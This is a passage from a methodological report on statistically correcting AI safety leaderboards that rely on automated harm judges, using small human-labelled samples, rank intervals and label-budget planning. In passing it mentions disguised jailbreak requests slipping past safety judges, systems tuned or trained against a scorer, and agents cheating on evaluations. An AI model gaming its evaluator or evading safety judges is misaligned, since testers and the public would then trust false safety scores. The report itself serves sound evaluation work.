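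Human errors matter less for rankings when they fall equally on every system, because equal error rates preserve the expected order, as they do with an automated scorer. If two reviewers each mislabelled a random 10% of each model's outputs, and 10% of those outputs were truly harmful, their kappa would be only about 0.39, but with enough outputs they would still rank the models correctly. High agreement does not protect against a bias that reviewers share. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers favoured literal translations because they were easy to rate, and adding more workers with the same preference would have made the wrong ranking look more certain.

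A tester can investigate a reversal by asking a second, separately recruited panel to rank the same systems under the same rubric. If both panels contradict the scorer, the scorer is probably wrong by that rubric. If the panels disagree with each other, the tester should report both orders or call the systems tied. In the 2025 translation contest, a second panel would almost certainly have confirmed that Gemini beat Tencent's system in Egyptian Arabic, but it could easily have reversed their order in Italian, where they nearly tied.

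## Estimating human-judged results from a small labelled sample

Few testers can pay people to read all 10,000 outputs behind a score, but many can pay for a few hundred labels. Testers can combine those labels with the automated judge's verdicts on the rest to estimate what the same people would have found if they had read everything.

### Multiplying by precision

For attacks, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied the flagged rate by the judge's precision. This removes false positives but leaves out harmful outputs that the judge missed. Suppose people would call 200 of a system's 1,000 outputs harmful. The judge catches 180 of these and wrongly flags 40 harmless outputs, so the flagged rate is 22% and the precision is 82%. Their product is 18%, two percentage points below the true rate of 20%.

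This correction can leave a rank reversal in place. If the judge catches 90% of the harmful outputs from a system with a human-judged rate of 20%, and 60% of those from a system with a rate of 25%, the products are 18% and 15%. The more harmful system still looks safer. To avoid this, people also have to label a random sample of the outputs that the judge did not flag:

human-judged rate = flagged rate × precision + (1 − flagged rate) × harmful share of unflagged outputs

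In the first example, 20 of the 780 unflagged outputs (2.6%) are harmful, which accounts for the missing two percentage points. But a sample of 100 unflagged outputs would contain only two or three harmful ones, so a small sample estimates this term poorly.

### Working back from the judge's error rates

A tester who knows the judge's true and false positive rates can instead solve the flagged-rate formula for the human-judged rate p:

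p = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges. For the two hypothetical models whose order the judge reversed earlier, the correction restores the human order. Model A's flagged rate of 22.5% becomes (22.5 − 15) / (90 − 15), or 10%, and Model B's 15.2% becomes 15%.

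The formula is unreliable when the judge flags harmful and harmless outputs at similar rates, because TPR − FPR is then close to zero and dividing by it magnifies small errors. In the table, the human-judged rate is 10% and the tester has mismeasured only the FPR. The accurate judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, and the weak judge has a TPR of 55% and an FPR of 45%.

| Error in the measured FPR | Estimate with the accurate judge | Estimate with the weak judge |
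|---|---|---|
| 1 point too low | 11.0% | 18.2% |
| None | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 1 point too high | 8.9% | 0% |
| 2 points too high | 7.8% | −12.5% |

Measuring the weak judge's FPR with a standard error of one point would take about 2,500 labelled harmless outputs. Some safety judges are even weaker on hard outputs. For three of the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, TPR − FPR was 2, 8 and 18 points on the balanced test, so the correction would multiply an error in the flagged rate by 6 to 50.

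With the error rates from the MLCommons calibration set, the formula gives a harmful rate of −42% for the benchmark's jailbreak prompts. An impossible estimate like this can at least show that the labelled outputs don't resemble the ones used for the ranking. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the two error rates into a constrained estimate and allows them to differ between kinds of output.

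Lee and colleagues also derive a confidence interval that accounts for the uncertainty in both error rates. They simulated a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, using 1,000 test outputs and 200 labels. Ordinary intervals around the raw score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected intervals did about 95% of the time. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates were also reliable, but at 18 to 27 points they were too wide to separate similar models.

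Human labels alone can do better than this correction. By Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge that is equally accurate on harmful and harmless outputs has to be right at least 89% of the time for the correction to beat human labels alone when 20% of outputs are harmful, and at least 93% of the time when 10% are. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough.

### Prediction-powered inference

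Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, avoid the unstable division by estimating the judge's average error directly. For a safety test, the method has four steps:

1. Run the judge on all N outputs, scoring 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless.
2. Choose n outputs at random and have people label them on the same scale.
3. For each labelled output, subtract the judge's score from the human label.
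4. Add the average of these differences to the judge's average score over all N outputs.

The difference is −1 for a false positive, +1 for a harmful output that the judge missed, and 0 when the judge and the person agree. Suppose the judge flags 23% of 10,000 outputs, and people label 500 of them. They find 25 false positives and 10 misses, so the average difference is (10 − 25) / 500, or −3 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 20%.

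The uncertainty has one part from each sample:

variance ≈ Var(score) / N + Var(label − score) / n

In this example, the 95% interval runs from 17.6% to 22.4%. If people called 20% of the 500 labelled outputs harmful, those labels alone would give an interval of about 3.5 points either way. The judge's scores narrow the interval because they cover 10,000 outputs, so we need the human labels only to estimate the judge's mistakes, which vary less from output to output than harmfulness does.

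Survey statisticians have long used the same formula, which they call the "difference estimator". The formula is valid for any judge, however bad, as long as people label a random sample and nobody has used those labels to build the judge. A tester who adjusts the judge's instructions until it agrees with the 500 labels will underestimate its errors on the other 9,500 outputs.

People also have to label the same unit that the leaderboard counts. If an attack counts as successful on a request when any of its 100 outputs is harmful, people have to judge whether any of those 100 outputs is harmful. Correcting the error rate for single outputs would not correct the success rate for requests, and labelling whole requests could take far more reading.

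### How many labels a comparison needs

Suppose 20% of a system's outputs are harmful and N is so large that the first part of the variance is negligible. A single human label then has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. For a standard error of two percentage points, the tester needs 0.16 / 0.02², or 400 labels. With a judge, the relevant variance is that of the difference between the human label and the judge's score. If false positives and misses are about equally common, this variance is roughly the share of outputs on which the two disagree. If they disagree on 4% of outputs, the tester needs 0.04 / 0.02², or 100 labels.

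Comparing two systems takes more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the 5% significance level, a tester needs

labels per system ≈ 7.85 × (variance for A + variance for B) / (difference)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², the square of the sum of the normal-distribution cut-offs for significance and power. The last two rows assume that both systems have rates near 20%.

| Goal | No judge | Judge disagrees on 4% | Judge disagrees on 15% |
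|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of 2 points, one system | 400 | 100 | 375 |
| Detect a 5-point difference, labels per system | 1,000 | 250 | 940 |
| Detect a 2-point difference, labels per system | 6,300 | 1,600 | 5,900 |

A judge that agrees with people 85% of the time therefore saves almost nothing, and a worse one would raise the number of labels above 400. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving the judge's scores a weight, λ:

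estimate = average label + λ × (average score on all outputs − average score on labelled outputs)

Setting the weight λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 leaves only the human labels. The method chooses λ from the data to minimise the variance, so the estimate is essentially never worse than one from human labels alone. In the example, the best weight for the judge that disagrees on 15% of outputs is about 0.53, which reduces the number of labels needed from 375 to about 287. For the better judge, the number falls only from 100 to 94.

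With the best weight and a large N, the saving depends only on the squared correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives the rule of thumb that a squared correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of labels needed by 50%, and 0.9 reduces it by 90%. The paper also shows how to calculate the correlation from the harmful rate, TPR and FPR, so a tester can plan the sample after a small pilot.

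The same judge saves less as harm becomes rarer. These savings are for a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%:

| Human-judged harmful rate | Labels saved by the judge |
|---|---|
| 50% | 72% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 2% | 23% |
| 1% | 13% |

Without the weight, using this judge on a system with a 2% harmful rate would take two and a half times as many labels as ignoring it. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect in skin images, 1.8% of which showed melanoma. Their best image classifier separated melanomas from other lesions fairly well but reduced the required labels only from 1,334 to 1,296. Judges will therefore help least with the safest models. Even if people find nothing harmful in 300 randomly chosen outputs, the harmful rate could be as high as 1% at the 95% confidence level.

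Testers can save labels by giving both systems the same prompts and comparing the answers prompt by prompt. Many prompts are easy or hard for both systems, and pairing the answers removes that variation. Suppose people would judge exactly one of the two answers harmful on 15% of prompts, and the systems' overall rates of harmful answers differ by five percentage points. Detecting that difference with human labels alone takes about 460 prompts, or 920 labels, compared with 2,000 labels for separate samples.

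These figures assume that outputs are independent, but outputs from jailbreak variants of the same request are correlated. If people label ten outputs for each of 40 requests, and labels within a request have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 labels give about as much precision as 143 independent ones. If the test has more requests, spreading the labels over them gives a more precise estimate.

### The factor-of-two limit

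Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that no cleverer formula can beat the weighted estimate in this setting. They consider yes-or-no labels and scores, outputs chosen at random for labelling, and estimates that are correct on average for any system. A judge can then multiply the value of each human label by at most

1 / (1 − squared correlation)

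Their main result is that this factor cannot exceed two if the judge agrees with people at least half the time but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its own task. Even unlimited verdicts from such a judge help no more than doubling the number of human labels.

The judge in the example can exceed that limit, cutting the labels needed from 400 to 100, because the example does not meet the second condition. The model "succeeds" on a safety test when its output is safe, which happens 80% of the time here, while the judge agrees with people 96% of the time. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general limit that covers this case. If the judge's error rate is at least a fraction ε of the model's failure rate (with ε no greater than 1), and the model succeeds at least half the time, the judge can cut the labels needed by a factor of at most 2/ε. Here ε is 4% / 20%, or 0.2, so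 the limit is ten, well above the fourfold saving.

The table compares the limits with what the best weight would achieve if false positives and misses were equally common.

| Model's safe outputs | Judge's agreement with people | Upper limit on the factor | Factor achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 96% | 10 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 85% | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 97% | 96% | 2 | 1.1 |

The first and last rows have the same agreement rate, but the model in the last row is much safer. On a safety test, the factor-of-two limit applies whenever the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model produces harm. The limit can apply even to a model less capable than the judge, such as a small model that refuses nearly everything.

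Dorner and colleagues' experiments suggest that large reductions in human labelling are rare elsewhere too. They calculated the best possible factor on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. With yes-or-no scores, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, on MMLU. Having the judge give a probability instead raised the factor somewhat, but it remained below two when the judge was weaker than the model it evaluated. The judges date from 2024. A better judge could reduce labelling further, but the limit would still apply whenever the evaluated models were safe enough.

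The proof assumes that every output is equally likely to receive a label. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) instead labels more of the outputs on which the model's prediction is uncertain. To keep the estimate correct on average, the tester divides each difference between label and score by that output's chance of selection. Suppose the judge errs on 300 of 1,000 uncertain outputs and on 100 of the other 9,000. Labelling a random fifth of the first group and a random fiftieth of the second takes about 380 labels and gives the same precision as about 615 labels chosen uniformly at random. The gain disappears if the judge errs just as often when it is confident.

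### Why each system needs its own correction

Measuring the judge's error rates once and applying them to all systems is cheaper than labelling a separate sample for each, but it cannot correct a rank reversal. The correction subtracts one number from every flagged rate and divides every result by another, so the order does not change as long as TPR is larger than FPR. Suppose a tester applies an average FPR of 8.5% and a TPR of 90% to the two hypothetical models. Model A's estimate becomes 17.2% and Model B's becomes 8.2%. The order is still wrong, and the gap has grown from 7.3 to 9 points.

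*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. It compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, which have known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, TPR − FPR was 38 points for Qwen's answers but only 9 for Gemma's.

| Method | Estimated lead for Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
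|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Error rates shared by both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate error rates for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered estimate for each model | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result look more decisive. Its estimate is almost exactly the raw gap divided by 0.38, the figure for Qwen. Only the last method put Gemma ahead, but it overstated the lead so much that its interval missed the true value. It also overstated the lead with a second judge. This is probably because the method relies mostly on the human-labelled sample when a judge is this weak, and the same unrepresentative sample would affect both results.

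Checking whether the judge's error rates differ between systems is useful but can give false reassurance. On mathematics questions, Fiedler's 95% interval for the difference in TPR − FPR included zero, and the two models were almost equally accurate. The shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, and the interval for that gap excluded zero. He recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model with intervals, stating whether the models shared a correction, and making weaker claims when the rates are poor or differ between models.

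A judge's high agreement with people does not make these checks unnecessary. Dorner and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of MMLU questions correctly, greatly changed the ranking of ten leading models when its answers replaced the answer key. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, hardly changed the ranking. In the worst case, a judge that agrees with people on 93% of every system's outputs could overstate one system's score by seven points and understate another's by seven, so it can reliably order only systems that are more than 14 points apart.

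Lee and colleagues make a reasonable case for using the judge's error rates instead of prediction-powered inference when testers reuse an old labelled set. Suppose half of that set is harmful and the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. The average label is 2.5 percentage points above the average score, so prediction-powered inference adds 2.5 points. If a new system is harmful 10% of the time, the judge would flag 13.5% of its outputs. The prediction-powered correction would raise that to 16%, further from the truth, while the error-rate formula would return 10%. But the formula works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new system, and the biology results show that this assumption can be badly wrong. Labelling a random sample of the new system's outputs avoids assuming that either the correction or the error rates carry over from the old set.

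### Intervals for ranks

Even well-corrected scores are uncertain, so a leaderboard should show a range of ranks for each system. One way to calculate this range is to compare every pair of systems and call one clearly safer only if the confidence interval for their difference excludes zero. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems clearly safer than it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of systems minus the number clearly more harmful than it.

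The intervals have to be adjusted for the number of comparisons. Five systems make ten pairs, and if all five were equally safe, ordinary 95% intervals would wrongly show a difference in at least one pair more than a quarter of the time. A simple remedy is to divide the 5% error allowance by ten, which raises the cut-off from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors.

Suppose five systems each have a corrected rate with a standard error of 1.5 points. If the samples are independent, the difference between two rates has a standard error of 2.1 points, so two systems need to be about six points apart to count as clearly different.

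| System | Corrected harmful rate | Range of ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 1–2 |
| B | 12% | 1–3 |
| C | 15% | 2–4 |
| D | 20% | 3–4 |
| E | 28% | 5 |

System A has the lowest estimated harmful rate, but the data are also consistent with B being safer. At a harmful rate of 20%, a standard error of 1.5 points requires about 710 human labels without an automated judge, or about 180 with the judge that disagrees with humans on 4% of outputs.

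*Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) builds rank ranges for chatbots by combining a small number of human comparisons with many from a language model. It checks how often each method's ranges fully contain reference ranges. Ranges based only on a strong language model's verdicts almost never did. Ranges that used some human comparisons did so more often, whether or not they also used the model's verdicts.

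These rank ranges also assume that developers finished each system before anyone labelled its outputs. If a developer uses the labels to choose the best of 50 versions, the chosen version's corrected score will be too low on average, just as the best of 50 raw scores would be. The developer then needs fresh labels, or a method such as SIREN, which Zhang and colleagues designed to separate the items used for selection from those used for the reported score.

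## Deciding which systems and outputs people should review

Correcting each system's score separately can take hundreds of human labels per system. Few testers can collect that many for 20 entrants, let alone for the 78 models on Gray Swan's tracker, so they have to choose which systems and outputs people will review. A bad choice can distort the ranking as much as a bad scorer can, and it is safest to choose before anyone has seen the scores.

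### A review procedure

A tester who wants human judgment to decide the order can follow these steps:

1. Write the rubric, including how to count unclear answers.
2. Freeze the submitted systems.
3. Draw a fresh random sample of requests, run every system on them and store the outputs.
4. Remove the system names and automated scores, then shuffle the outputs.
5. Have people label them, with a second reviewer checking part of the sample.
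6. Combine the labels with the automated scores to correct each system's rate.
7. Publish a range of ranks for each system.

The rubric is set first because a tester who has seen the results can change which model wins by changing the rules. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 small language models on five benchmark suites. In the four safety suites, harmful answers scored 0, safe ones 1 and ambiguous ones 0.5. Ambiguous verdicts were very common, partly because weak models often produced gibberish or irrelevant text. Counting these verdicts in different reasonable ways changed the ranking significantly, even though the outputs stayed the same.

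Suppose Model A gives 40 safe, 10 harmful and 50 ambiguous answers, while Model B gives 60 safe, 30 harmful and 10 ambiguous ones. If each ambiguous answer earns half a point, both models score 65%. If the tester leaves out the ambiguous answers, A leads, 80% to 67%. If only clearly safe answers count, B leads, 60% to 40%.

MLCommons defines its rating scale in one document and the rule that turns ratings into violations in another. Maple and colleagues explain that this lets the consortium revise either one independently. Changing the threshold would not require people to relabel everything, but the tester should still fix the threshold before the review begins.

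Freezing a system also means storing its outputs promptly. MLCommons chose ten models but tested only eight, because the company hosting them changed its service shortly after the selection. Even a model that stays online can change if the provider alters how it runs.

Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged outputs mixed together, because they will expect to find harm if they know a judge has flagged everything in front of them. When labels are scarce, it may be better to cover more systems than to collect several opinions on each output. Maple and colleagues found that their human labels seemed to vary less between annotators than between the systems that wrote the responses, so they recommend labeling outputs from more systems in future.

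The published ranges should cover both sampling error and scorer error. MLCommons could not yet do this, so it withheld each system's results for individual kinds of harm. It had only 24 original requests for each kind, and any margin it reported would have ignored the scorer's mistakes. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes performance on a fixed benchmark from performance on similar items the model has not seen, and the range depends on which one is being claimed. If people read every output from a fixed test, no sampling error remains for that test, but performance on new requests is still uncertain.

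Official guidance supports much of this procedure, though none of the guidance was written for safety leaderboards. NIST invited comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) in July, written by government institutes from nine countries and the European Union. It recommends checking automated judges against a representative human-labelled sample, using separate data for tuning a test and for final results, and reporting uncertainty. It also describes automated evaluation as useful for screening alongside periodic human review.

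The network's guidance does not specify how large the human-labelled sample should be, and it excludes tests of safeguards, of how models tend to behave and of AI agents. Members were still discussing how to evaluate agents when they met in Seoul that month, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### A budget of 2,000 labels

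Suppose a tester can pay for 2,000 labels and has 20 systems, each of which produces harmful outputs about 20% of the time. The table compares three ways to allocate the labels. All three use only human labels and a separate sample for each system.

| Plan | Labels | Standard error of a difference between two systems |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 100 for each of 20 systems | 5.7 points |
| Screening, then a final | 40 for each of 20, then 300 for each of 4 | 8.9 points in screening, 3.3 in the final |
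| Finalists chosen by automated score | 500 for each of 4 | 2.5 points |

With an even split, two systems have to differ by about 11 points before a 95% interval for their difference excludes zero. Among the finalists in the second plan, about 6.4 points is enough. That plan suits a reader who mainly wants to know which systems are safest. It gives little information about the order of the other 16, so the tester should report them as one broad group.

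The tester should not reuse the screening labels to rank the finalists, because luck in those labels helped determine which systems became finalists. If all 20 systems had the same true harmful rate of 20%, the four finalists would average about 12% in screening, and the top-ranked one about 8%. With fresh labels, all four would average about 20%. Pooling the two sets would make all four look safer than they are and give the screening winner an unearned advantage of about 0.7 points over the fourth finalist. Pooling would also reduce the standard error only from 3.3 to 3.1 points, so the tester loses little precision by keeping the sets separate.

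Screening can eliminate the safest system. If the true rates of the 20 systems were one percentage point apart, screening with 40 human labels per system would keep the safest one out of the final round about a third of the time. A good judge could reduce this risk by making the screening estimates more precise.

The third plan gives the most precise comparison of finalists but chooses them only by automated score. Reviewers would never see a good system that the scorer underrates. Contests where people judge only the systems with the highest automated scores have the same weakness. One remedy is to add a fifth finalist, either picked at random or promoted because its screening labels look much better than its automated score. Splitting the 1,200 final labels five ways would raise the standard error from 3.3 to 3.7 points, which is reasonable when entrants may have tuned their systems to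 the scorer.

In *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) adjust the allocation continuously instead of in two stages. Their method uses the current ranking to decide which models people should evaluate next, so most of the effort goes to the top models. They prove that their algorithms are optimal in their setting and report that the method distinguishes the top models better. A safety tester who also wants to publish each top model's rate of harmful outputs should still collect a fresh sample at the end.

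### Choosing outputs

Once the tester has chosen the systems, the simplest way to choose their outputs is at random. A random sample captures every kind of mistake in proportion to how often it occurs, but reviewers end up labeling mostly obvious refusals. Other methods select outputs that seem more informative.

| Method | What reviewers see more of | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Ordinary outputs | Few harmful ones if harm is rare |
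| By verdict, with some from each side | Outputs the judge flagged | Each unflagged label has a large effect |
| Where judges disagree | Outputs at least one judge got wrong | Overlooks mistakes that all the judges share |
| Near the threshold | Outputs on which the judge seems unsure | Overlooks confident mistakes |

The last three methods produce an unrepresentative sample, so the tester has to weight each label by the inverse of its output's chance of selection:

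harmful rate = sum of (label / chance of selection) / total number of outputs

Suppose an automated judge flags 200 of a system's 1,000 outputs. People read 100 of the flagged outputs and find 70 harmful, then read 40 of the 800 unflagged outputs and find 2 harmful. Of the 140 outputs they read, 72 are harmful, or 51%, which is far too high an estimate for the whole system because flagged outputs are overrepresented in the sample. Each flagged output had a 1 in 2 chance of being read and each unflagged output a 1 in 20 chance, so the harmful ones are weighted by 2 and 20 respectively. The estimated total is 70 × 2 + 2 × 20 = 180 harmful outputs, or 18%.

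A tester who reviewed only the flagged outputs would report 14% and miss the other 40 harmful ones. This kind of review can miss far more. With the most effective disguise in the audit of Chinese-language judges, the judges missed most of the unsafe answers, and people who checked only the flagged answers would not have discovered this.

Choosing outputs for human review by the judge's verdict takes fewer labels than choosing them at random, provided people review both flagged and unflagged outputs. For example, if 20% of a system's outputs are harmful, and a judge catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, a tester without the judge needs 400 human labels to estimate the harmful rate with a standard error of two percentage points. Using the judge to correct the estimate from a random sample reduces that to about 131, and dividing the labels optimally between flagged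 and unflagged outputs reduces it to about 108. Three in five of those 108 labels go to unflagged outputs. Lee and colleagues also include an adaptive rule for dividing human labels to make the confidence interval as narrow as possible.

These methods are examples of importance sampling, which *Metric Match* (2026) describes as choosing outputs according to how much each is expected to contribute to the estimate's variance. This depends on a good guess about where the judge goes wrong. Scores near the threshold are a poor guide to those errors when the judge can barely tell harmful outputs from harmless ones, as with JailJudge on Llama's outputs. They are also a poor guide for a system trained against the judge, because the training pushes its outputs' scores well past the threshold.

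*Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), a study of automated text labelling, describes two ways to focus human review on texts the language model may have mislabelled. The first selects only the texts on which the model is least confident. The other texts have no chance of selection, so weighting cannot correct for the mistakes among them. The second predicts where the model is likely to be wrong, samples in proportion to that prediction, and mixes in 10% uniform sampling. This mixture limits each label's weight to ten times what it would be in a plain random sample.

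Another option is to choose the requests that best separate the leading models. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2025) tested a method of this kind on 23 datasets. The method found the best model with 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest alternative. The reduction was largest on XSum, a summarisation test where a program can compare every model's summary with the same reference. On a safety test, people have to judge each model's answer separately, so the method would probably reduce their reading by less.

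### When judges agree

Testers may be tempted to skip any output on which several judges agree. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much that agreement is worth. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference for each of the 1,000 items was the majority verdict of 100 people. Kohli calculated

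effective number of judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Here r was 0.39, so the nine judges provided as much information as 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the figure above about 2.6.

All nine panel members gave the same answer on 319 items, and that answer was right 91% of the time and wrong on 29 items. If they had made their mistakes independently, unanimous answers would have been right about 99.99% of the time. The majority was wrong on 37% of the remaining items, so a tester could reasonably sample those more heavily, but skipping the unanimous items would have left a tenth of the panel's mistakes undiscovered.

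*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that a unanimous verdict from ten open-weight judges was worth about 3.5 independent votes. Counting every vote as separate evidence can therefore mislead. In the paper's tests on samples of 100 answer pairs, doing so gave a statistically significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when the analysis counted each pair once.

Neither study focused on attacks, which seem to make shared mistakes more common. *A Coin Flip for Safety* assembled 971 outputs on which at most one of four safety judges agreed with people. When all four were wrong, they gave the same verdict, so a review limited to disagreements between judges would have missed those outputs.

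### Signs that a system needs more review

Some systems deserve extra labels because their automated scores are more likely to be wrong:

- The developer has submitted many versions, or may have tested many in private.
- Entrants can run the scorer themselves, or can run a similar one.
- The score has suddenly improved without a matching improvement on other tests. People can compare outputs from the old and new versions to see whether the gain is real.
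- The outputs look different from those used to check the judge, perhaps because they are in code, in another language or in an unusual format.
- The system's lead is smaller than the judge's likely error.

A result that makes little sense is another reason for people to review outputs. In the MLCommons benchmark, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 appeared safer under attack than when given the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that these models may not have understood the disguised requests, that they may have recognised them as attacks, or that the judge may have failed to decode the answers. People could probably distinguish between these explanations by reading a sample of the answers, but not from the scores alone.

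To review an agent, people may have to read the whole record of what it did. NIST recommends checking these records for cheating and using AI tools to extend human review. The international network's guidance adds that testers should validate such tools against human labels.

None of these signs proves a score is wrong, since a real improvement can also be sudden. They also cover only failures that somebody has anticipated, so part of the review should remain random. If the tester in the earlier example reserved 200 of the 2,000 labels for suspicious cases, the standard error among the four finalists would rise from 3.3 to 3.6 points.

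### Withholding and rotating the test

A tester can also make tuning harder by keeping the items and the scorer secret. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, Stanford and Harvard, 2026) analyses this as a game in which an evaluator announces how it will choose tasks, a developer decides what to train for, and the evaluator then tests the model. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. If it draws a task at random from a hidden list, the developer does best by preparing for everything that might appear, possibly including tasks the evaluator had not thought of.

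This works only if the developer's guess about the test resembles what matters to the public, and each round of testing reveals more of the real list. When the evaluator reveals k new tasks per round from F possible tasks, Truong and colleagues prove that after t rounds

loss from specialising ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + F)

where B is the largest possible difference between two models' scores on any task. With 400 possible tasks and 10 revealed per round, this limit reaches 20% of its maximum after ten rounds and 50% after 40. Revealing 40 per round would take it to 50% after only ten. Using fewer tasks slows the leak but makes scores noisier, with 10 tasks giving about twice the standard error of 40.

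Their solution is to keep adding tasks in neglected areas, guided by sources such as users' reports of failures. In simulations based on MMLU-Pro, the worst policy was to publish every task and rarely update the test, which they say is the default for many benchmarks. The evidence for their solution is still mostly theoretical, because the experiment simulated the developers and the proofs depend on beliefs that are hard to measure.

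The argument applies less well to scorers. Drawing one of several judges at random would make it less useful for a developer to learn a single judge's quirks. But the developer could still exploit mistakes that the judges share, and Kohli's results suggest that even a large panel may share many. Rotating judges is therefore a useful addition to human labels but can't replace them.

MLCommons withholds its attacks. It also withholds its judge's models, prompts and thresholds so that developers can't tune to them, but it publishes the scoring rules and the judge's error rates. The secrecy is incomplete because the 264 original requests come from a public practice set. Defense One (2026) reports that NIST has also started a voluntary testing programme with data that developers have not seen, beginning with image analysis.

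Rotation makes scores harder to compare over time. Attacks increased unsafe answers by an average of 19.8 points in an early version of the MLCommons benchmark and 7.6 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn that the drop is not direct evidence of safer models, because the models, requests, attacks and judge had all changed. Running each new judge on stored outputs from the previous round would at least separate changes in the judge from changes in the systems.

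Secrecy also makes a ranking harder for outsiders to check, as Truong and colleagues acknowledge. MLCommons addresses this by keeping the full records for authorised auditors. Another option is to publish each set of items after retiring it.

### Cost, delay and harm to reviewers

RAND describes the cost and slowness of expert grading as a constraint on large-scale evaluation. The cost depends heavily on who reviews the outputs. If a trained reviewer takes three minutes per output and earns $40 an hour, 2,000 labels cost $4,000. If a specialist takes ten minutes and earns $150 an hour, the same number of labels costs $50,000. A tester could have trained reviewers read everything and send specialists only the outputs in which the model seems to help. If that were 30% of the outputs, the total would be about $19,000.

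The delay need not be long, since ten reviewers could finish 100 hours of reading in two working days. Recruiting them and resolving disagreements would probably take longer. Publishing the automated ranking in the meantime is risky because developers may advertise it, as Tencent did with its translation system. A leaderboard could list new systems without a rank until people have reviewed them.

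Harm to reviewers is the most serious of these objections, because more money does not remove it. Reading violent or abusive material for hours can be distressing, and how much of it reviewers see depends on the sample. In the earlier example, where the target standard error was two points, the 400 labels needed without a judge would include about 80 harmful outputs. A random sample corrected using the judge would include about 26. Dividing the sample by the judge's verdict in the best proportions would require fewer labels but expose reviewers to about 38 harmful outputs, so a tester may prefer the random sample for the worst categories.

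Reviewers should also be able to refuse categories and limit how long they work on disturbing material. Child sexual exploitation needs stricter handling. Maple and colleagues note that it is the only category in their benchmark whose content has no lawful purpose, and they asked child-safety experts to review their approach to it. Testers without such help should leave the category out of human review and state that no person has checked its scores.
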